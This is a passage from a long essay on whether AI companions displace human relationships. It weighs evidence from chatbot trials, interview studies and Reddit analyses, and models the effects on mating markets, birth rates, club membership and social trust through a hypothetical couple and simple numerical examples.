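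In a much larger trial from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured social interaction with real people, loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

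An early version of the paper reported some differences between the groups, but the revised analysis found no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, and socialized less with other people.

That last result does not prove displacement, though news reports could easily present it as proof from a randomized trial. The researchers randomized the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use. A participant whose friends were away that month may have used the chatbot more and socialized less for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so if all nine combinations had reduced human contact by half an hour a day, comparing them would have shown no difference.

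Neither trial found that assigning people a chatbot, or a more engaging one, made them see less of other people. But the small trial could have missed a moderate effect, and the large one compared chatbots only with other chatbots. The trials are better evidence against sudden, large displacement from light use than against gradual displacement in people who chose an artificial partner and talk to it every night.

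### How an artificial partner could crowd people out

Interviews are better evidence of how displacement might happen than of how often it does. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been romantically involved with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Most thought the relationship had done them good overall, but several described seeing less of other people or caring less about them.

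The simplest way an artificial partner can displace human company is by taking up time. A student who began confiding in Replika before an exam was soon texting it every night until she fell asleep. She gave up video games and stopped joining calls with her friends. Only some of the time she spent with the chatbot would otherwise have gone to her friends, so the hours someone spends with an artificial partner are a poor measure of the hours other people lose.

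A user's loss of interest can affect someone who is still in their life. A 23-year-old woman said that she now took her troubles to her AI companion first, and that talking to it made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim" but did not think it was a big problem. Chen and Hiniker did not interview him. Of their cases, this is the closest to Adam and Beth. Asking how many hours the couple spent together might not have revealed her loss of interest.

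Some participants compared people with an artificial partner that never disagreed. A 19-year-old man treated the chatbot Grok as a perfect model and found that he noticed other people's faults sooner. Another man realised he wanted a girlfriend to be somewhat more obedient, because the companion he had created accepted him unconditionally. He knew this was unrealistic but could not help wishing for it.

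Some people also become less tolerant of the ordinary work of human company. One man said that real people require small talk and effort, while an AI is instant and easy. He did most of the talking with his AI companion and seldom asked how she felt. A 21-year-old woman said that after so much validation from her chatbot, she found it harder to comfort others when they were going through a bad time. Her friends might get less support from her even if they see her as often as before.

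One 20-year-old woman felt she had already had an ideal relationship with her AI companion. She thought she could now accept whatever marriage her family arranged, even one without love, provided it did not harm her. In such a marriage, her husband would have her company and a survey would record them as living together, but she would have given up on romance with him before they met.

These accounts come from 16 people whom the researchers found through online communities or because they had spoken publicly about their relationships. The accounts also rely on people's own explanations of changes that might have happened anyway. A woman may turn to a chatbot because she is losing interest in her boyfriend, and later blame the chatbot for it.

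### Few ties to lose, and practice for human ones

The same interviews also contain a good deal of evidence for selection, meaning that people who already lack company are more likely to turn to artificial partners. One participant turned to Character.AI during a lonely period at university, with no family or friends nearby. Another said he would need his AI companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life. Many had difficult families, and one man believed he was too ugly for anyone to want him. People who have no friends to see are not giving up time with friends when they talk to a chatbot.

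Human company sometimes displaced an artificial partner. A 20-year-old woman started a relationship with a chatbot after her boyfriend left her. As she recovered, she spent more time with her friends, and about two months later she deleted the app. A survey taken during those two months would have recorded her as a heavy user with little human contact, but not that the break-up came first.

Others used their companions as practice for human relationships. One woman learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset instead of exploding later, and a man thought his companion had made him a better boyfriend for the future. The student who stopped calling her friends later described her summer with Replika as a trial run. She said its pep talks had given her confidence, and when she started college she made friends whom she would once have been too awkward to approach. A three-week trial would have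 shown Replika either displacing human company in the summer or complementing it in the autumn, but not both.

Such reports deserve the same caution as the reports of harm. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to think it had improved their relationships, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. But Guingrich and Graziano found no significant connection between this view of the chatbot and scores on the social health questionnaire. Either the questionnaire missed a real improvement, or people who feel close to a chatbot tend to credit it with social benefits they haven't had. Beth would learn more by asking Carl and Dora, as well as Adam, whether Adam had become better company.

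### Why Reddit posts cannot give a rate

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify what Reddit posts said about their writers' lives. The sample was 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from a forum of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. The claim that about 1% of users have replaced a human relationship with an AI is a misreading of this study.

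| What the post reported | Share of all 1,506 posts |
|---|---|
| A human partner who knew about the AI | 4.1% |
| An AI that had replaced human relationships | 1.1% |
| An AI kept secret from a human partner | 0.7% |
| Avoidance of real relationships | 4.3% |
| Better human relationships | 3.1% |
| Damaged human relationships | 2.0% |
| Neutral or mixed effects on human relationships | 4.0% |

The 1.1% amounts to about 17 posts. In 72.1% of posts, the writer was single or did not mention a human partner, and the classification did not separate the two. Only about 6% of posts said anything more definite about how the AI fitted in with human relationships. The 17 posts about replacement make up about 18% of that smaller group, so replacement looks rare or fairly common depending on which total is used.

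Neither percentage describes users in general. The study counted posts, so a person who wrote ten times was counted ten times. The sample contains the posts that rose to the top of a forum founded to support such relationships, where expressions of regret may be less welcome than engagement photographs. People who tried a chatbot for a week and went back to their friends have little reason to post there, and so do people who have withdrawn so far that they no longer want even a forum. When the researchers repeated the classification with a second language model, the two sets of results matched only moderately.

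The posts are more useful as a range of cases. One member with borderline personality disorder found ordinary conversation exhausting because they kept looking for signs of rejection. Talking to an AI was restful and left them more energy for human friends, so in this case the AI clearly complemented human company. Another member wrote that asking why she preferred an AI was like asking why she chose filet mignon over a hot dog found on the ground. Her case could be displacement, or selection if men had treated her badly long before she started talking to the AI.

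A different way of counting produces much higher figures. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 exchanges between people and AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, then used a language model to look for signs of behavioural addiction, including "life disruption". The model found that sign in 25% of exchanges where the AI acted as a coach and 19% where it acted as a guardian, and less often where it acted as a romantic partner. If that pattern is real, an AI can come between people without acting as a romantic partner. But the category combines damage to offline relationships with damage to personal goals, so it would include a student who neglected only her coursework. The model also inferred the disruption from what people wrote, and nobody checked whether it had happened.

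### A study that could tell the hypotheses apart

In the clearest test, researchers would recruit people who want an artificial partner, give half of them access at once by lottery, and ask the other half to wait. They would record everyone's human contact before the lottery and for at least a year afterwards, preferably with short diaries, and would count time with a spouse, with friends and with colleagues separately. Questioning the spouses and friends would also help, because they might notice that someone was physically present but no longer listening. If the first group came to see less of other people than the waiting group, artificial partners would be displacing human company. If both groups had little company at the start and stayed the same, the explanation would be selection, meaning that people who already have little company are more likely to want an artificial partner.

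Keeping people on a waiting list for a year would be difficult when similar apps are free. An easier design is to pay a random half of existing users to stop. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). People who gave up the site for four weeks spent some of the time they saved with family and friends, and some of it watching television alone. A similar trial with artificial partners could estimate how much of that time users would otherwise spend with other people.

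Companies sometimes accidentally run a crude experiment on whether artificial partners displace human company. In February 2023, as Pang and colleagues recount, Replika suddenly removed its erotic role-play, and some users grieved as if they had lost a human partner. Researchers who had been tracking those users' social lives could have compared them with users of other apps. But grief might keep people at home or send them to their friends, so people who lose an artificial partner may not socialize as much or as little as they would have if they had never had one.

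Researchers could improve on the Character.AI survey without an experiment by asking about human contact each time they survey people. Displacement would become more plausible if a person's chatbot use usually rose before their human contact fell, and selection would become more plausible if it rose afterwards. Even then, an event such as a divorce or a move to a new city might cause both changes.

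### From today's chatbots to much better partners

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial partners that forget things, cannot share a meal and change with every software update. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, 13 of the 16 participants had conflicts with their AI companions, and seven broke up with them, though five went back. Some left because they had recovered from a bad period. Others lost interest because the companion kept forgetting earlier conversations, or because it could discuss films but had never watched one. Much better technology would remove most of those reasons for leaving.

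If most of today's users had little company to begin with, their use of chatbots has deprived other people of little. A partner as good as Adam's would also attract people with spouses and active social lives, who have much more human contact to give up. So even a perfect trial finding that today's chatbots don't displace human company would not settle what happens when a different group of people wants artificial partners.

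The benefits could grow too, since a better companion would probably be a better coach. But practising with an AI increases human contact only while the person still wants that contact. Someone who learns to hold a conversation with an AI, and then finds its conversation better than anyone else's, no longer has that reason to talk to people.

Trials can already test whether some design choices in AI companions affect how much contact users have with other people. One participant's AI companion turned her down for three or four days, telling her to love someone in the real world, and accepted her only after she pleaded repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues suggest companions that join in conversations and activities with a user's partner, family or friends. Researchers could randomly assign people to companions that encourage human contact firmly, weakly or not at all, and see whether their friends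 hear from them more. The result would be relevant to a superintelligence, which could design its artificial partners to encourage human contact.

Trials can also vary the quality of chatbots, but only within the range that exists. The MIT and OpenAI researchers did this on a small scale when they compared text with two voices, and found no significant difference. Further improvements could still matter, because a choice between two companions depends on which one is better. Suppose Adam would rate an evening with Beth at 8 out of 10. If his chatbot improved from 2 to 6, he might spend just as many evenings with her, but if it improved from 7 to 9, he could stop spending nearly all of them with her. Researchers who had tested only chatbots rated up to 6 would have correctly reported that the better ones did not displace anyone.

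## What withdrawal does to mating markets and birth rates

Beth was affected because her own husband left. A stranger's withdrawal can also affect people who are still looking for a partner, because each person's prospects in a mating market depend on who else is in it. Some of them lose when others withdraw, and some gain. The effect depends as much on who leaves as on how many people do.

### Who loses when twenty men leave

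Suppose 100 men and 100 women each want a partner of the other sex, and everyone ranks the other sex in the same order. The highest-ranked man pairs with the highest-ranked woman, the second with the second, and so on down to the hundredth. Woman 50 might prefer man 49, but he prefers the partner he has. Now suppose 20 men leave for artificial partners.

| Who leaves | Effect on the women | Effect on the remaining men |
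|---|---|---|
| The 20 lowest-ranked men | Women 81–100 have no partner; the rest are unaffected | None |
| The 20 highest-ranked men | Women 1–80 drop 20 places; women 81–100 have no partner | Each gains 20 places |
| One man in every five, at all ranks | Woman 40 drops 10 places and woman 80 drops 20; women 81–100 have no partner | Man 50 gains 10 places and man 100 gains 20 |
| The 20 highest-ranked men and the 20 highest-ranked women | None | None |

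Whenever only men leave, the 20 lowest-ranked women end up alone, even if the men who left ranked far above them. These women could take artificial partners without depriving anyone else of a match, since no men are left unpaired. When men and women leave in equal numbers at the same ranks, the couples they would have formed are lost and everyone else pairs as before.

The men's gains are externalities too, and they can be nearly as large as the women's losses. Suppose the highest-ranked partner is worth 100 points, the next 99, and the lowest 1. If the top 20 men leave, the women lose 1,810 points in total, but the remaining men gain 1,600, so the overall loss is 210. If the bottom 20 men leave instead, the women lose 210 points and no man gains. The overall loss is the same, but only 20 women are affected, whereas the departure of the top 20 men changes everyone's prospects.

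That exact equality depends on each place in the ranking being worth one point. Even without it, counting only the people who lose can greatly exaggerate the damage. Mill gave losing competitors no claim, but anyone who counts a woman's drop of 20 places should also count a man's rise of 20.

The example describes people before they settle down. If Adam left Beth after they had settled down, she would not immediately move on to the next husband in the ranking, and her loss would be much larger than a drop of a few places.

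### When people want different things

People don't all agree on whom they find attractive. Suppose, as an extreme case, that how well any two people suit each other is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The best of *n* candidates then scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.99 with 100 candidates, 0.80 with four and 0.67 with two.

A thinner pool now hurts everyone who stays, even if equal numbers of men and women leave, but the loss is much larger in small pools. Halving a pool of 100 lowers the average best match by 0.01, while halving a pool of four lowers it by 0.13. City-dwellers in their twenties would hardly notice moderate withdrawal, but it could matter a great deal to a gay man in a small town or a widow of seventy.

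The formula assumes that the best candidate is free and willing, and that looking through candidates takes no effort. *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) relaxes these assumptions in a model of people searching through profiles. Adding users to a small pool makes searching more worthwhile, but in a large pool they make choosing tiresome and add competition. The chance that any two people like each other falls as a pool of any size grows, partly because each has more profiles to move on to. If the model is right, some departures from a crowded dating app might help those who stay.

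A person can also keep dating but compare every date with the artificial partner at home. This partial retreat can have large effects even though nobody has left the market. Suppose two people meet, each values an artificial partner at *r*, and each values the other at some random amount between 0 and 1. Each accepts the other only if that amount is greater than *r*, which happens with probability 1 − *r*. If their opinions of each other are independent, a meeting ends in a match with probability (1 − *r*)².

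| Worth of the artificial partner (*r*) | Chance of a match if both have one | Chance if only one has one and the other would accept anybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 10% |

If *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average number of meetings people need to find a match rises from four to 25. The last column shows the effect on someone like Edwin, if he wants no artificial partner and would be happy with any of the women he meets. When *r* is 0.8, four out of five of them turn him down.

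The few couples who match think more highly of each other. An accepted partner is worth 0.9 on average when *r* is 0.8, compared with 0.75 when it is 0.5. So better artificial partners might produce fewer but happier couples. People already turn down dates when they would rather be single, so an artificial partner changes nothing until it is better than being alone. After that, each improvement removes a larger fraction of the remaining matches than the one before.

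### What happened when men became scarce

No society has yet lost a large part of its mating market to artificial partners, but prisons and wars have removed many men from mating markets. In *Male Incarceration, the Marriage Market, and Female Outcomes*, Charles and Luoh (2010) compared groups of Americans defined by race, area and age. Americans tend to marry within these groups, and imprisonment had grown at very different rates across them. Where more men went to prison, fewer women married, and those who did had husbands of modestly lower quality. The gains from marriage also shifted towards men.

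This is roughly what the ranking example predicts, including the benefit to the men who remain. But besides removing men, prison costs families an income, and a criminal record can make a man less attractive as a husband after his release. Stéphane Mechoulan's *The External Effects of Black Male Incarceration on Black Females* (2011) compared states over time and did not find an effect on black women's marriages. The American evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

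Which Frenchmen died in the First World War depended less on their prospects as husbands, because France conscripted nearly all its young men. *Marrying Up* (Abramitzky, Delavande and Vasconcelos, 2011) compared French regions that lost more men with regions that lost fewer. In the harder-hit regions, men became more likely to marry and women less likely. Men were also less likely to marry women of a lower social class, more children were born outside marriage, and divorce became rarer.

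In an earlier version of the study, Abramitzky, Delavande and Vasconcelos (2010) found that a man's chance of marrying into a higher class rose by 8 percentage points when the number of men per woman fell from 1 to 0.90.

Artificial partners could produce a similar imbalance if more men than women chose them. If the 31% of young men and 23% of young women who had tried a simulated romantic partner in the Wheatley Institute's survey all gave up human partners, 69 men would remain for every 77 women, or about 0.90 men per woman. This is an extreme case, since trying a chatbot once is very far from giving up human partners, but even a difference of a few percentage points between the sexes could matter if withdrawal became common.

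France also shows that the ratio of single men to single women doesn't determine marriage rates by itself. Knowles and Vandenbroucke (2015), in *Fertility Shocks and Equilibrium Marriage-Rate Dynamics*, found that a single Frenchwoman's chance of marrying in a given year was about 50% higher after the war, although there were 28% fewer single men per single woman among people aged 20 to 40. The war had interrupted courtship for four years, so many men who would normally have married early were still single. Knowles and Vandenbroucke estimate that the presence of these men among the unmarried explains two thirds of the rise.

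These findings are compatible with those of Abramitzky and colleagues, because a woman may have a better chance of marrying in the years just after a war and still be less likely ever to marry. The findings also mean that if artificial partners drew 20% of single men out of the mating market, marriages would not necessarily fall by 20%.

Suppose a town has 100 single men. Half are keen to marry, and each of them has a 20% chance of doing so this year. The other half are reluctant, and each has a 4% chance. The expected number of marriages is 12. If 30 of the reluctant men withdraw, that number falls to 10.8, but if 30 of the keen men withdraw, it falls to six. Today's users may mostly resemble the reluctant men, but a partner as good as Adam's would attract keen men too.

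The comparison with war deaths is imperfect, partly because people can return from retreat. A quarter of those who stayed in the Character.AI study had given up chatbots within a year. Women could also retreat in large numbers, which would leave the sexes balanced and remove the remaining men's advantage. Even in war, surviving men do not always gain. Knowles and Vandenbroucke mention research by Elizabeth Brainerd on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, where both sexes became less likely to marry even though men were scarce.

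### What dating apps did to marriage

Dating sites and apps are closer to artificial partners in one respect, because they also give people an easily available alternative to their current partner. Ershov and colleagues measured how much people in each American county used dating websites from 2002 to 2013 and dating apps from 2017 to 2023, excluding the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. They then looked at marriages and divorces the following year.

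| | Effect of 1% more use on marriages | Effect of 1% more use on divorces |
|---|---|---|
| Dating websites, 2002–2013 | No clear effect | 0.50% more |
| Dating apps, 2017–2023 | 0.40% fewer | 0.33% fewer |

A county with many single people will have many app users and may have few marriages, even if the apps have no effect on marriage. To get around this, Ershov and colleagues predicted each county's app use from use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. They reasoned that an app is more worth joining when it has more users nearby, and assumed that nearby use affects local marriages in no other way. As they acknowledge, this is a strong assumption, because a regional change in attitudes to marriage, for example, could affect both nearby app use and local marriages. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large, at about 4% fewer marriages for 10% more app use.

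The effects differ between groups, which the averages don't show. On the websites, use by older people accounted for most of the extra divorces, while use by younger people led to more marriages and no increase in divorces. More use of apps aimed at LGBTQ+ people also raised marriage rates. These groups differ in how hard it was for them to find a partner before. A longer list of possible partners helps someone a lot if they knew of few, but someone who already had plenty may keep looking.

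Ershov and colleagues suggest that the websites tempted some married people, especially older ones, by improving their alternatives. That describes Adam fairly well. The researchers think the apps reduced the number of couples that formed, because users could see another profile so quickly and learned so little about each person. Similarly, *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) cites a study of Tinder's launch on American college campuses that found a sharp rise in casual sex but no effect on lasting relationships.

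These results make it more plausible that an attractive alternative can reduce marriage and end existing marriages, even when nobody intends it to. They do not measure how large the effect of an artificial partner would be. A man who leaves his wife for someone he met on a website will often end up in another human couple, whereas after Adam left, only Beth went back to the mating market. But artificial partners might satisfy people who would otherwise spend years on dating apps. If most of those people were never going to settle down, their departure could improve the apps for everyone else.

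### Fewer rivals and less fighting

Young men with poor prospects of finding a partner compete harder for status and take more risks, and some become violent. In *Artificial Intimacy* (2021), Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at the University of New South Wales, suggests that artificial lovers might ease this competition by giving such men some of the intimacy they would otherwise go without. If he is right, the benefits extend beyond their rivals to people who might otherwise have been robbed or assaulted.

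The argument is strongest where men outnumber women. If 110 men compete for 100 women and the ten lowest-ranked men withdraw, no woman loses a partner and the remaining men have less competition. If there are only 100 men and ten withdraw, ten women are left without partners.

But the evidence that a surplus of men makes a society more violent is inconsistent, according to *Female-biased sex ratios in urban centers create a "fertility trap" in post-war Finland*, which notes that surpluses of men often go with more stable families. One explanation is that the rarer sex can bargain for what it wants. According to *Patterns of Family Formation in Response to Sex Ratio Variation*, this theory predicts that men will offer more commitment when women are scarce and less when men are scarce. If many men withdrew, then on this theory women would lose bargaining power, even those who still found husbands.

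History suggests that people do not always benefit from being scarce. In the French colony of the St Lawrence Valley between 1670 and 1750, men at first greatly outnumbered women. *Sex ratios and union formation in the historical population* reports that women then typically married before they were 18, and that the typical age rose to about 22 as the numbers evened out. The share of men still single at 45 did not depend on the imbalance. Competition among men seems to have led girls to marry younger, and many of them might have been better off with fewer suitors.

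Brooks's suggestion also depends on whether an artificial partner makes a frustrated man calmer. It might, if loneliness drives him. But if he wants other men's respect, an artificial girlfriend will not earn him much of it, because anyone can download one. A waiting-list trial could test this, but it would need to be very large to detect a change in serious violence, which is rare.

### How many births would be lost

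The effect of retreat on births can be estimated roughly from three numbers. Let *s* be the share of people who retreat, *q* the number of children they would otherwise have had, relative to the average, and *d* the share of those children they forgo. Then:

new birth rate = old birth rate × (1 − *s* × *q* × *d*)

Suppose the old rate is 1.6 children per woman, close to the present American rate. Suppose also that 10% of people withdraw, that they would otherwise have had half as many children as average, and that they forgo 80% of those children. The new rate is then 1.6 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.536, a fall of 4%.

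| Share who retreat (*s*) | Their expected births relative to average (*q*) | Share forgone (*d*) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 80% | 1.536 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 80% | 1.472 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 80% | 1.408 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 80% | 1.216 |

Nobody knows the values of *s* and *q*. If artificial partners mainly attract people who would have stayed single anyway, *q* will be low and even widespread use will not reduce births much. Better artificial partners would probably raise both *s* and *q*.

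The formula leaves out births lost by those left behind. Suppose 10 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women retreat. If they do so before anyone has paired off, the remaining 90 men and 90 women can still form 90 couples, and the formula works. If they retreat after everyone has married, and choose independently of their spouses, they break up about 19 couples. If none of the abandoned spouses remarries, the effective share is 19% instead of 10%, and the birth rate in the example falls to 1.478. Retreat from existing marriages can therefore prevent nearly twice as many births as the same amount of retreat among single people.

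Even a small fall in the birth rate, from 1.6 to 1.536 children per woman, has effects that compound over generations. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady without migration. For every 100 people in one generation, there would be about 44 in their great-grandchildren's generation at a rate of 1.6, and 39 at 1.536. Most of this decline would happen without artificial partners, though they would add to it.

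### Phones, broadband and births

The closest evidence concerns phones and the internet. Fertility in the typical rich country fell from 1.71 children per woman in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo think digital technology caused a large part of the fall because it made many shallow connections easy to keep up, which left people less time for the few deep relationships that lead to children.

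In the model, each person has a stock of "depth" in close relationships, which shrinks by 15% a year and grows only with time spent on those relationships. The chance of a birth is 1 − e^(−*D*/10), where *D* is the stock of depth. This chance rises with depth, but by less and less as a couple becomes closer. As phones get cheaper and better, leisure time spent on them becomes more enjoyable. People then give less time to their relationships, depth declines, and births fall some years later.

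Hudson and Moscoso Boedo fitted the model to American data from 2007 to 2024. Average depth falls from 4.06 to 3.18. With these values, the formula gives a fall in the chance of a birth per period from about 33% to 27%, or roughly 18%. The actual number of children per adult aged 25 to 44 fell by a similar proportion, from 1.305 to 1.064. When they kept the price of phones relative to wages at its 2007 level, the fall was 43% smaller.

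There are good reasons to be cautious about that 43%, which is a result inside the model. Nobody observed depth directly. The researchers chose five of the model's parameters to match six figures, so a close match was likely. The model implies that leisure away from close relationships rose from 25% of people's available time in 1997 to 49% in 2007. That jump is hard to believe because this leisure includes television, which Americans already watched a lot of in 1997. The model also makes births fall too early. It predicts a drop of 17.3% between 2007 and 2019 across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but the actual drop was 10.8%.

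The researchers also looked for direct evidence in American counties, using the fact that broadband and phone masts are expensive to install in hills and mountains. In counties that got 10 percentage points more 4G coverage because of their terrain, teenage birth rates fell by 9.8 points more between 2003 and 2018. This may be good news, because most teenage pregnancies are unplanned, and a teenager who avoids an unwanted pregnancy by staying at home on her phone has not lost a family she hoped for.

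The evidence on marriage is more relevant to Beth and Edwin. With the same approach, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo estimate that having full 4G coverage from age 18 to 25, instead of none, lowers the share of women who ever marry by 34 percentage points. Coverage went from none to nearly universal within about a decade, so this would imply an extraordinary fall in marriage between women born ten years apart. The true effect is probably much smaller, and rugged counties may differ from flat ones in ways the study could not fully control for.

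For births to adult women, the results point in both directions.

| What the researchers compared | Women aged 20–24 | Women aged 25–29 | Women aged 30–34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband in their county when they were 18–25 | 1.09% fewer births | 0.65% fewer | No clear effect |
| Broadband in their county when they were 25–32 | No clear effect | 1.49% more births | 0.66% more |
| Changes in broadband within the county over four years | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

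Each figure is for a 10-percentage-point increase in broadband. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that the exposure that matters is in the years when people form relationships, and that four years is too short for depth to decline. They also admit that counties with good broadband tend to be urban, with women having children later, which could explain the increases. That would make it harder to trust the decreases too, because both come from comparing much the same counties.

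*Does Broadband Internet Affect Fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) found that access to fast internet in Germany led highly educated women to have more children, apparently because they could work from home and combine a job with a family. It found no such effect on less educated women. *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) similarly describes the effects of home-working technology as ambiguous, varying with education and the number of children a woman already has.

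An artificial partner would do little to help parents work from home, so the German result is weak reassurance about Adam. It is better evidence that one technology can affect births in several ways. Adserà considers how AI might change births through jobs, fertility treatment, dating algorithms and the information people see about parenthood, but doesn't discuss artificial partners. Some of these effects could offset births lost to retreat. Parents might also have more children if machines gave them more free time. Adserà cites a survey in which experts in Britain and Japan expected machines to take over about 39% of the time people spend on domestic work within ten years, but only 28% of the time they spend caring for others.

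Artificial partners could also have a larger effect than phones. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo assume that digital technology can replace some of what a relationship provides, such as stimulation and background companionship, but not practical cooperation, physical attachment or the chance of having children. An artificial partner as good as Adam's could replace most of the cooperation and attachment as well, though not the chance of having children.

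### Children without romance

People can have children with someone they are not in love with. For much of history, families arranged marriages largely with children and property in mind. Today some friends raise a child together without a romantic relationship, and other people use sperm or egg donors. An artificial partner might make such arrangements easier, because parents whose romantic needs were met elsewhere would have less to quarrel about. The young woman who told Chen and Hiniker she could now accept a loveless arranged marriage might have as many children as she would have otherwise.

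In the formula, this possibility lowers *d*, the share of children that people forgo. If *d* fell from 80% to 40% in the original example, the birth rate would be 1.568 instead of 1.536. Having children outside romantic relationships could therefore halve the fall in the birth rate, if enough people wanted to do it.

At present, few single people find other ways to become parents. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's analysis, about 70% of the fall in the number of children per American adult since 2003 came from fewer people being married, and only 30% from married people having fewer children. That 70% might have been smaller if single people had readily found other ways to become parents. In Finland, however, about three quarters of the recent fall in first births happened among people who already had partners, so getting people into couples is not always enough to keep births from falling.

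Raising a child with a friend also takes years of the cooperation and compromise that an artificial partner lets people avoid. Someone who withdraws because he finds people tiring is unlikely to agree to it. A man like Adam might be willing, though. He could have a child with Beth, live nearby and share the care, which would give her part of what she lost. She might still refuse, because she wanted to raise children within her marriage.

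### Who pays for fewer births

The clearest losers are people who wanted children but could not have them because their partner left or they never found one. Beth is alive now, so we can recognize her loss without a theory of how large a population should be. Her parents may also lose the grandchildren they hoped for.

Lower birth rates also affect taxpayers and pensioners. In most rich countries, people of working age pay for the pensions and care of the old. If every generation of workers were 4% smaller than otherwise, and pensions stayed the same, each worker would have to pay about 4.2% more towards them. This cost comes late, because for the first twenty years or so, having fewer children saves money on schools and childcare. Those who eventually pay include people not yet born and today's children, who will still be working when the smaller generations join them and will later depend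 on those generations for their pensions.

Some people also gain from fewer births. Children may get more attention from their parents and teachers, and people compete less for houses and land. Lee, Mason and colleagues (2014), in *Is Low Fertility Really a Problem?*, studied 40 countries and concluded that low birth rates strain government budgets, but that moderately low ones can raise the general standard of living. Very low birth rates lower it. A drop from 1.6 to 1.536 births per woman would therefore cost taxpayers something without clearly making people poorer overall, while a drop to 1.2 would be much more worrying.

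The pension argument is weakest if a superintelligence could supply everyone with an ideal partner, which is also when retreat would be most common. Such a superintelligence could presumably also grow food, nurse the sick and do most other work, so the old would no longer depend on having enough young workers. The remaining losses would be those that money cannot easily make up for, such as Beth's, and whatever people lose by living in a society with few children.

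Even where fewer births cost taxpayers money, it is hard to justify a complaint against Adam in particular. A priest, a childless couple and a woman who puts her career first all impose the same cost, and hardly anyone thinks they owe it to the public to have children. Society could reasonably respond by helping people who want children to have them, and by sharing the cost through taxes that Adam pays too.

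The children Adam and Beth would have had will never exist, so on the usual understanding of harm, they are not harmed by not being born. Some philosophers still think the world is worse if fewer happy people live in it. Whether a process like CEV should give possible people a voice is a separate question. If fewer births harm anyone now alive, they harm people like Beth, her parents and future pensioners.

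## What withdrawal does to friendship and social trust

Carl and Dora wanted Adam as a third player, not as a husband, but they also relied on him in ways they may not have noticed. He phoned everyone to arrange their evenings, and Dora met several of her other friends at his parties. When a friend withdraws, other people lose his company and the gatherings and introductions that depended on him.

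Lost introductions are easy to overlook because the people who would have met never find out. Suppose Adam has 12 friends who do not know one another, which makes 66 possible pairs. If one pair in 20 would have become friends through him, his retreat prevents about three friendships, though it would prevent none if he never introduced people.

### The third member to leave

Suppose a club has ten members and can meet only if at least eight come. Each member gets one point of enjoyment from every other person in the room, and at first everyone always comes.

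| Departure | Members left | Loss to each of them | Total loss to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Third | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Like the choir that needed 20 singers, the group closes when too few members remain. If seven people could still have met, they would have lost only seven points from the third departure instead of 49.

Members sometimes miss evenings, so departures weaken a club before it closes. If each member comes nine evenings in ten, independently of the others, a club of ten has enough people on 93% of evenings. With nine members that falls to 77%, and with eight to 43%. The first two departures therefore do more harm than the table shows.

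Partial withdrawal can do as much harm as leaving. If all ten members stay in the club but each comes only 70% of the time, because they have someone pleasant to talk to at home, the club can meet on 38% of evenings. That is slightly worse than if two members had left for good.

A club can also recruit, merge with another club or find something that seven people can do. These remedies work well when few people retreat but less well when many do, because the other clubs are short of members too.

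### From acquaintances to strangers

Social trust is people's willingness to rely on others they do not know. Researchers usually measure it by asking survey respondents whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be careful. The political scientist Robert Putnam popularized the view that trust grows out of repeated contact. A man who borrows money from Dora, a fellow club member, has a reason to repay it, because he will see her every week and the rest of the club will hear about it if he doesn't. Dora learns from many such dealings that people mostly keep their word, and comes to expect the same of strangers. If this view is right, people in a town whose clubs close will slowly become more suspicious of one another, and those who never wanted an artificial partner will have to live with that.

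People plausibly behave better towards someone they will meet again. It is harder to show that spending time with acquaintances makes people trust strangers, partly because trusting people may be more likely to join clubs. Erik van Ingen and René Bekkers, in "Generalized Trust Through Civic Engagement?" (2015), used repeated surveys of the same people and found that joining groups raised trust only slightly, if at all. Eric Uslaner argued in *The Moral Foundations of Trust* (2002) that people learn to trust strangers mainly from their parents and change little afterwards.

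Salma Mousa (2020) tested the step directly in Iraq by randomly assigning Christian amateur footballers to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates became friendlier to Muslims in the league, and more of them were still training with Muslims six months later. But they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in the mostly Muslim city of Mosul. The communities were recovering from a war, so contact may do more elsewhere. Still, if the critics are right, Carl would miss Adam but would not become warier of strangers.

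No study appears to have measured whether artificial partners change how much non-users trust other people. The closest evidence comes from older technologies that gave people a reason to stay at home.

### Television in Java

Some villages in East and Central Java get more television channels than others because of where the mountains are. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, used these differences in reception to study about 600 villages. ("Social capital" means the groups and ties that connect people.) He compared villages within the same district and allowed for differences such as altitude and distance from a city. For each extra channel, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio.

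| | Average | Change with each extra channel |
|---|---|---|
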